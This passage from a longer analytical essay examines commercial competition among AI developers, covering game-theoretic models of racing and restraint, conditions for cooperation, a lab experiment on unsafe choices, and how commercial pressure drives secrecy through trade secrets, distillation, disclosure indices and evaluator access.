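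When the prize makes up half of the industry's value, the risk is 75%. If it makes up a quarter, developers use only 8% of their compute for capability research and the risk falls to 49%. If it makes up three quarters, they use 95% and the risk rises to 81%. The risk also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

None of these figures is a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that 5% of it goes to safety, that the prize is half the industry's value, and that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research. κ is the value that makes them choose that half. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for AGI would have to be to make developers spend half their compute on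 research when they would otherwise spend only 0.33%. It is not evidence that the contest is that strong. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumptions.

The model also leaves out revenue from customers, a serious omission for companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute bills. A developer that uses 95% of its compute for research and 5% for safety has none left to serve customers. The common rule is extreme in the other direction, since 0.06% is close to a halt. If the rule could delay AGI by no more than a year, its best result would be 30 months and a 47% risk.

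One developer's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to 0.06%, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down and can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, the two rivals also slow down, but not enough to offset the risk from their continued racing.

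Requiring more safety work also has limited effect if developers can still choose their speed. With 25% of compute reserved for safety, the racing developers put the other 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%. Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit.

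If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so the incentive to race would disappear and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Each developer's research would also move the others forward by the same amount, so each would have to consider all the danger its work added. This doesn't contradict *Racing to the precipice*, where knowing more about rivals increases the danger. The teams there learn how close their rivals are without learning what their rivals know, which gives them a reason to hurry. In practice, publication would work less well, because developers would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the results. A developer that published alone would mostly give away its lead.

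### Whether being first pays

These results depend on a head start giving a large advantage. If a lone fast developer in the two-developer game wins 60% of the time instead of 80%, going fast is worthwhile only if V exceeds 250. If it wins less than about 56% of the time, no prize is large enough to make going fast worthwhile. Halving κ in Gan's model similarly reduces the risk from 75% to 49%.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts that the AI race will have a winner. He points out in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) that Facebook became more useful to each person as others joined, which helped it stay ahead. Chatbots have little of this network effect, and people can switch between them fairly easily. Furman compares better models to faster cars: a racing driver needs the fastest, but the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour is irrelevant to most people. If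 he is right, the group of customers who will pay extra for the best model is getting smaller, though it includes people working on cybersecurity and advanced research.

Technical knowledge also spreads to rivals. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues mainly that the United States and China are not in a race, but much of its evidence concerns companies. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It kept the methods largely secret, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese developers obtained for this purpose through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

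Arbel and Tokson add that developers' performance rankings change from month to month, and that customers increasingly treat models as interchangeable. Companies selling interchangeable products usually have to compete on price, so even the leader may earn little from its lead. OpenAI's early success with ChatGPT didn't secure its position, and Anthropic now has much higher revenue.

Anthropic's rise also shows that a lead can be extremely profitable while it lasts, partly because customers can easily switch to the developer that is ahead. They can leave just as easily, so a past lead does little to protect a developer that falls behind. Weak network effects therefore shrink the prize for winning once and for all, but developers still face pressure to keep up. Furman expects the companies to be "constantly racing". This is still better for cooperation than a race with a permanent winner,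 because a developer that slows down and loses its place can hope to win it back.

That hope would be much weaker if an early lead could sustain itself. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists three ways it might. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its models, which attracts more users. Customers find it harder to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits and working methods. And a developer with better models in-house can use them to build the next ones faster.

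In one model, two firms choose between releasing a possibly unsafe product now and testing it first. The bigger the advantage of moving first, the more likely they are to release too early. This problem is worse when their technologies are similar, because if one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too. Each firm therefore expects to face a real competitor later and has more to gain by releasing first. In other cases in the model, competition makes firms too slow, because each waits for the other to find out whether the technology is safe.

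AI that speeds up AI research is the best reason to expect a large prize. If three months of research now yield what used to take a year, a three-month lead is worth four times as much. According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei argued in September 2026 that this had begun, and that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was now building its own successors. A developer could also use its best model for research without releasing it. Rivals would then have no answers to copy and might not know what was possible, so the leaks that kept earlier leads short would shrink.

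Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this would produce a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware, industrial capacity and electricity limiting how fast anyone can go, and they think rivals will catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. But rivals can catch up only if they start soon enough and can afford the hardware. Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND. In the model, a small lead sometimes fades and sometimes grows into permanent dominance, depending on how strongly success feeds back into further success. The leader can become dominant even without self-improving AI if its profits pay for hardware that the follower cannot match. Because the model covers economies and assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and stays under control, its results apply only loosely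 to companies, though the point about profits and hardware does seem to fit developers that are spending most of their revenue on compute.

Developers must decide how fast to go before anyone knows how large the prize is, so their expectations matter more than its actual size. Furman observes that their valuations and spending are what one would expect from companies trying to win most of the market. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room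 for an agreement both sides would rationally accept.

Developers are unlikely to race less just because past leads have been short. In the two-developer game, a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 300 has the same effect as a certain prize of 60, and at 60 both developers go fast. A developer could think that probably no one will ever hold a lasting lead in AI and still find it worthwhile to race for one.

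## When profit-seeking rivals still hold back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would do the same. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*.

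In the two-developer game with the larger prize, a rival's promise to slow down would not change the other developer's choice. Hassabis and Amodei, by contrast, describe companies that would stop if the others did. Even companies that care only about profit could be willing to do this, because a catastrophe would end the winner's profits along with everyone else's. Real developers also deal with each other for years, so a company that speeds up now may lead its rivals to speed up later.

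### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats careful development as a collective action problem. Being careful includes testing a system thoroughly, delaying its release until it is safe, and abandoning it if it never is. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies more heavily than AI companies for safety failures.

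Their analysis uses a simple game with four payoffs. The numbers here are invented:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| You are careful | a = 10 | b = 0 |
| You are careless | c = 8 | d = 4 |

If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice when pa + (1 − p)b is more than pc + (1 − p)d. With these payoffs, p has to be above 67%. Askell and colleagues draw five conditions for cooperation from the inequality: high trust (p), high shared upside (a), low exposure (a high b, so that a developer loses little by being careful alone), low advantage (a low c, so that a developer gains little by exploiting a careful rival) and high shared downside (a low d). Changing any one of the four payoffs by 2 in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the trust needed from 67% to 50%.

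Commercial investment probably reduces trust between developers. A company that has promised investors rapid growth has an obvious motive to break an agreement, and its rivals know this. If investment also makes the company more secretive, its rivals have less evidence that it is keeping its word. A stock market listing helps a little, because the company has to publish accounts that show roughly what it spends on research.

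Investment should increase the shared upside, since a large market is worth more to the companies in it if customers keep trusting the product. It should also increase the shared downside, because a company worth $1.5 trillion has much more to lose in a disaster than a start-up. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Askell and colleagues point out that this could lead companies to give too little weight to the worst accidents.

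Investment harms cooperation through exposure and advantage. Compute commitments make slowing down alone more expensive, so b falls. A bigger prize raises c, the reward for speeding ahead of a careful rival. If c rises from 8 to 9.5, the trust needed rises from 67% to 89%, and if c is above 10, no amount of trust is enough.

Money strengthens some reasons to cooperate and weakens others, and the five conditions alone don't show which effect is larger. Askell and colleagues warn that modeling AI development as a game played once makes cooperation look harder than it is. When companies interact repeatedly, they can build trust early and have to fear retaliation if they cheat. They add that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single game again. A company that could gain a permanent lead in one burst of progress would have little reason to fear its rivals' response.

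### How much danger makes restraint pay

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about their own profits would slow down without government intervention. Their model works as follows:

1. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). It can change its speed at any time.
2. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, somewhere between 0 and 1. It stands for the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with.
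3. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The danger may grow as that firm gets further ahead of safety.
4. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

Suppose that both firms start exactly at the threshold. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year. If both pace themselves to match safety, it grows at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to annual growth, and pacing pays at least as well when the danger is at least that large:

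effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant yearly rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the actual danger, which may rise over time.

If g = 0.5, so that safety advances at half of top speed, and α − β = 0.1, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace. Joint pacing then pays only if the danger is at least 5% a year. Even at 4% a year, which means a 33% chance of a disaster within ten years, two profit-maximising firms would rather race together.

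Whether firms actually pace is a further question. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its own. There are two cutoffs. The lower one is the same as the condition above, (1 − g)(α − β), and the upper one is (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, they come to 5% and 15%:

| Effective hazard | What can happen from a tie at the safety threshold |
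|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not |
| 5% to 15% | Either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium |
| Above 15% | Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not |

The upper cutoff is higher because it applies to a firm that slows down alone. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but also suffers less from its rival's progress, so its net loss depends on α − β. A firm that slows down against a rival that always races gets no such relief and loses the full α. It will slow down only if it is in the lead, so that its own restraint removes the danger for a while, and only if the danger is above 15%.

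Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, yet they can remain stuck in a race that neither can profitably leave on its own. If they are already pacing, the threat of a race can keep them pacing. Each firm matches the safety threshold as long as the other does, and both race forever once either departs from it. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that is racing.

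In the model, making both companies ten times as profitable doesn't affect whether joint pacing is worthwhile, because it multiplies the value of racing and the value of pacing equally. The choice depends on how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If customers pay more for each improvement, so that α − β doubles to 0.2, joint pacing is worthwhile only if the danger is at least 10% a year, rather than 5%. Investment in faster progress also raises this threshold. If α − β is still 0.1 but investment doubles the top speed of development while safety research advances no faster than before, profits grow by 20% a year in a race and still by only 5% with pacing, so the danger has to be at least 15% a year.

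Fiercer competition for the same customers reduces the lower cutoff but not the upper one. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.25 while α stays at 0.3, the lower cutoff falls to 2.5%, because firms that both race mostly take customers from each other. The upper cutoff stays at 15%. The firms have more to gain by pacing, but a firm already in a race finds it no easier to slow down alone.

Fudenberg and Koh leave out fixed costs, which probably make restraint harder. A company with revenue of 100 and a fixed compute bill of 80 has a profit of 20. If a better model raises revenue by 10%, profit rises by 50%. Large compute commitments could therefore make profits much more sensitive to capability, so that companies would hold back only when the danger is greater.

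Investment can also help if it funds safety research that raises g. With g at 0.9, the lower cutoff falls from 5% to 1%, because firms give up little by staying at the threshold. Patience also helps when the danger grows over time, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race. Investors who want quick returns would make pacing harder to sustain.

Pacing is also demanding for whichever firm is ahead. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, and then they proceed together. If capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader doesn't wait, because waiting would take too long and its existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to keep if firms make it early.

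### What rivals can see of each other

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their analysis as a fixed delay, during which the rival can't see the new capability. A firm that secretly breaks an agreement can then race for the whole delay before its rival responds. If g is 0.5 and the delay is a year, the firm gains a lead of six months of full-speed progress.

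The firms can tolerate longer delays when the danger is greater. With α and β at 0.3 and 0.2 as before, and future profits discounted at 20% a year, pacing fails in the model however short the delay is if the danger is below 5% a year. At 6%, a delay of more than about eight months makes cheating worthwhile and pacing breaks down. At 10%, pacing survives delays of up to four years, and above 15% it survives any delay.

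These limits are probably too generous, because an unreleased model in this version creates neither profit nor danger. A real unreleased model could do damage inside the company or help build its successor. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by sharing ongoing research with an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

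Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that can never restart once they stop, each of which suspects the other of being the kind that would never stop. If both plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to wait until it sees that the other has done so. Waiting is too dangerous when news travels slowly, but somewhat faster news reduces the danger enough that the plan fails.

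In their example, the danger is so extreme that a disaster is more likely than not within one unit of time, and each firm sees only a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If a firm takes two units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If the average delay is 1.25 units, that plan fails and they race until disaster. Below about 0.83 units, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow almost at once. A moderately quick inspection scheme could therefore be worse than a slower one, though only within a narrow range of trust.

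*Racing to the precipice* found that knowing rivals' capabilities often makes a race more dangerous, but its model assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) include luck in their model, so that a small lead only improves a team's odds. Teams that learn they are close then cut corners on safety, while teams that learn they are far apart take more care. The first effect is larger only when small leads are highly decisive. When luck matters more, the race is often safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

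Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Without it, the race is more dangerous, partly because weaker teams take more risks and partly because each team relies on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

For an agreement between developers, knowing whether a rival has sped up is more useful than knowing exactly how good its models are. In *Racing to the precipice* and Emery and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't respond if a rival breaks a promise. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which is why being able to see what their rivals are doing can keep them holding back.

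### How people behave in an invented race

These models assume that companies calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave in a race. Their main analysis used 338 online participants in 172 pairs. The participants in each pair played competing companies. In every round, each chose to develop either safely, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafely, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's previous move, progress and risk.

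Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half that in a tie. A winner who had played unsafely might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

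From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the two rates didn't differ significantly. Participants' general taste for gambling, measured in an earlier task, didn't predict their choices either.

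The rival's last move was a much better predictor. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a participant would play unsafely were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' opening moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of falling behind was in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the patterns as cause and effect.

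The participants' choices worked out badly for them. In an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe would expect to earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe would expect 27 each if the maximum risk was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. But players had a strong incentive to cheat once, because a single unsafe move against a rival who always played safe was enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move would have raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

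Few real races are decided by half a step, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much a developer gains by cheating slightly. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, which removes the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Participants couldn't talk, sign an agreement or call in an inspector, and they played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes. A company has lawyers, safety staff and years of dealings with its rivals. The finding most likely to carry over to companies is that people respond to recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, as one would expect in repeated play. One developer's decision to cut corners could therefore spread to others, but visible restraint might spread too.

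### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who think developers can't stop racing often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* identifies this as a central assumption of the case for racing, and rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states, argues that the race is instead a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

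An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows how the answer depends on the danger. If neither side builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), both get 0. If one builds it and keeps control, it gains W and its rival loses W. If the builder loses control, both suffer a doom worth −D. When q is the chance of losing control, a side that races against a rival that has paused expects (1 − q)W − qD. This is less than 0, and pausing is therefore the better reply to a pause, when

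q > W/(W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of doom. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, an agreement to pause could hold without enforcement, though each side would still need to verify that the other was complying. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be possible.

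The argument refutes the claim that racing is always the best choice, but the best reply is that a stag hunt can still end in a race. A side that pauses while its rival races is certain to lose, so it must be confident that the rival will pause too. In the essay's game, the confidence it needs is (1 − q)W/(qD), where q is the danger, W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the side needs 81% confidence when the danger is 12% and 44% when it is 20%. Doubling the value of winning raises the 44% to 89%. Commercial money can therefore wreck an agreement by raising the trust required above what the rivals have, without turning the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

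The essay's ratio of nine to one also fits a person better than a company. Someone who expects to die in a catastrophe may well think it far worse than winning is good. A company that counts only its own profits would lose only its business. If it values that business at no more than the prize, the threshold is 50% or higher. Developers' leaders may give their own fear of catastrophe more weight than profits, but investors who don't share that fear would judge the same pause by what it costs them.

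*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states for which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing removes a state's own share of that risk. If both states fear losing control of AI enough, both pause. With somewhat less fear, they may be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it. If they fear it less still, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. The leading AI companies are close together and often change places, so this last case may fit them better than it fits most pairs of states.

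Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Askell and colleagues expected this to make cooperation harder, because careful companies would fear being exploited by less worried ones. In the essay's game, a developer that puts the danger at 20% is willing to pause alongside a rival that shares this estimate. But a rival that puts it at 5% does better by racing whatever the first developer does, and if the first developer knows this, it will race too.

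## Whether commercial money makes developers secretive

Developers can keep an agreement to show restraint only if each can see roughly what the others are doing. Commercial money gives them reasons to reveal less, mainly because a method earns its inventor little once rivals can use it too.

### What a secret is worth

A method that gets the same results with 10% less compute saves a developer $100 million a year if its compute bill is $1 billion, and $7 billion if the bill is $70 billion, roughly what Anthropic owes for the year to September 2027. Once rivals have the method, they can cut their prices and the developer has to follow, so keeping it secret for a year is worth about 70 times as much to a developer with the larger bill. Publishing also has benefits, such as a good reputation among researchers the developer would like to hire, but those have probably not grown 70-fold.

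A drug company can publish a discovery and still profit from it, because a patent stops others from selling the drug. Patents protect AI methods less well. The inventor has to describe the method publicly, and a rival can then use it inside its own data centre, where the patent's owner can't see it. A Science article by Celina Zhao, reprinted by Roughly Daily, gives the usual example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017 and patented parts of it, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla told Zhao he doubts that anybody pays Google for it.

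Developers rely on trade secrecy. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, but only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that lets its staff talk freely can lose that protection, so company lawyers have a reason to restrict even conversations that would do the business little harm, including some about safety.

Rivals can also learn a method by hiring people who know it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies there use confidentiality agreements and lawsuits. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer took confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied.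 In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but let xAI amend it. British law gives employers more power to restrict moves to competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some staff in Britain not to work for rivals for up to a year.

These measures have not stopped knowledge from moving between companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Researchers who leave have to hand back their files, but they still remember which experiments failed. Current and former staff told Nolan that one attraction of OpenAI and Anthropic was stock in companies that had not yet gone public, so the commercial money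 that makes secrets valuable also helps competitors hire the people who know them.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival learn from a model without hiring anyone or seeing any code. The rival writes many questions, collects the model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce the rest. It still has to pay for its own basic training, but it avoids much of the work of finding out how a good model should respond, which can take many failed experiments.

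Distilling a competitor's model can save a developer a very large amount of money. Anthropic documented three Chinese developers distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges. Even at a dollar an exchange, which is probably too high, these would have cost $16 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than 250 times as much on training models in 2025. The developers averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, so each account could have looked much like an ordinary customer's.

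Distillation weakens a developer's other defences, because rivals can train their models on its model's answers even if it keeps its code secret. The obvious remedy is to sell less informative answers. When a model works through a mathematics problem, the final number is of little use to a rival, but the rival can use the steps to train its own model to solve similar problems. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full text. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, listed "competitive advantage" among the reasons, along with users' experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The argument for monitoring is that a developer can learn more from reasoning it hasn't trained to look presentable. But because the full text is hidden, only OpenAI can monitor it, unless it gives others access.

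Developers also restrict who may use their models. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and in August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken the terms. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* adds that OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models at programming, writing and safety. OpenAI called such comparisons normal industry practice and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for evaluation and safety work. A developer that wanted to protect its business without obstructing safety work would set roughly these limits.

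### How much developers disclose and publish

The broadest measure of secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score companies on whether they disclose 100 items of information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

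This fall overstates the change, because Wan and colleagues revised the items and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some long-standing participants did become less open, though. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral and Meta, which had both built their reputations on releasing models for anyone to use, account for 71% of these losses. The new items may explain some of their losses too, but not every company's. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

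If companies hide information to keep it from rivals, they should be most secretive about what rivals could use, and the evidence partly fits this. Wan and colleagues find that companies disclose least about training data and training compute, which would help a competitor, but also about how people use the models and how that use affects the economy, which would help a competitor less. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) disclose much more than those that sell to consumers. Business customers often want to know what they are buying, so commercial pressure can favour openness when buyers ask for it.

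Training code is a clearer test of secrecy between developers, since other developers would be its main readers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of them and made it open source for four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Companies now make over 90% of notable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts or training data sizes of several of their largest ones.

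The evidence from published papers is mixed. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded under 2% of AI papers in 2015 and over 11% in 2020, and that this share has since fallen by 14%, which would leave it near 10%. That is a small decline for a period in which developers supposedly became secretive. AI research as a whole has become more open. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. They found that the share of experimental papers with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. But all these counts cover only published work, so they miss any methods that companies chose not to publish.

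Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis also found almost no correlation (0.017) between an AI company's valuation and the number of papers it published. Their study, summarised in Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, covered all 317 AI companies that had reached a valuation of $1 billion by 2025. In 166 of these companies, no employee had ever taken a leading part in a scientific paper. The companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, eight researchers had led five or more papers.

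That result doesn't rule out the possibility that commercial money makes developers more secretive. The study leaves out companies worth less than $1 billion, and many of the companies it includes apply other people's models and may never have had much to publish. Because it compares companies with each other, it could miss a company publishing less as it grew richer. It also doesn't count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work.

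### What changed at Google DeepMind

Before the current boom, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, leading companies began asking staff to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. The timing fits a commercial explanation well, because ChatGPT showed how much demand there was for paid AI products.

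The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and to its teams' place in the wider research community.

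The length of the embargo suggests a commercial motive. A technique that gives Google an advantage today will probably be common knowledge in six months, so the delay preserves most of its commercial value. A dangerous technique would usually still be dangerous six months later. Short delays can serve safety when somebody needs time to repair a flaw, and computer security researchers often allow this time before they publish one. But an embargo on a whole class of strategic papers looks more like an attempt to protect a lead.

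Former researchers also said that DeepMind held back papers showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and papers exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Protecting inventions doesn't explain this, because a rival gains no technique from learning that Gemini did badly on a test. Google may only have wanted to avoid embarrassment or a quarrel, but this kind of secrecy is worse for safety than withholding inventions, because other developers need reports of what models do wrong.

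Researchers who dislike limits on publishing can leave, which might deter companies from imposing them. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. The data company Zeki, which compiled these figures for Nolan, thinks the publication rules may have contributed. They can't be the main cause, because a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and neither is known for publishing its methods freely. Most of these researchers seem to have cared more about better pay, or working for a company that was doing better, than about freedom to publish.

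### Competition and safety as reasons for secrecy

In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. Few people in his position have been so frank, and his answer is better evidence than the report's wording, which doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

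The safety reason for secrecy has since become stronger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a better training method could let somebody build a powerful model with fewer resources, so developers and governments may have to restrict publication of the riskiest methods. It adds that protecting methods from theft has probably received less attention than protecting model parameters. A developer that took these concerns seriously would guard the same information as a purely commercial one.

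A company that keeps its work secret to prevent misuse can still let a trustworthy outsider inspect it under strict conditions. If the company is worried about rivals, it has a reason to refuse, or to control what the outsider says afterwards, even if the public would be safer for knowing. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). They said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to competitors. One proposal was for the developer's employees to watch the evaluators as they worked.

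Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not ask to approve whole reports. These are reasonable positions for a company with real secrets. But facts about how a developer trained a model can be both its most valuable property and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous, so someone has to decide whether to publish them. Under a contract that Reuters saw, the developer made that decision, because the evaluator could not publish confidential information without its consent.

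Public disclosure laws meet the same objection. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied, with varying detail, while xAI sued in federal court, arguing that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that technology companies long made similar arguments against openness in computer security. Openness spread anyway, apparently without crippling the industry. This is encouraging for a law that requires only summaries, but it is weaker evidence about disclosing the training methods on which AI developers spend billions.

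### The dismissals at OpenAI

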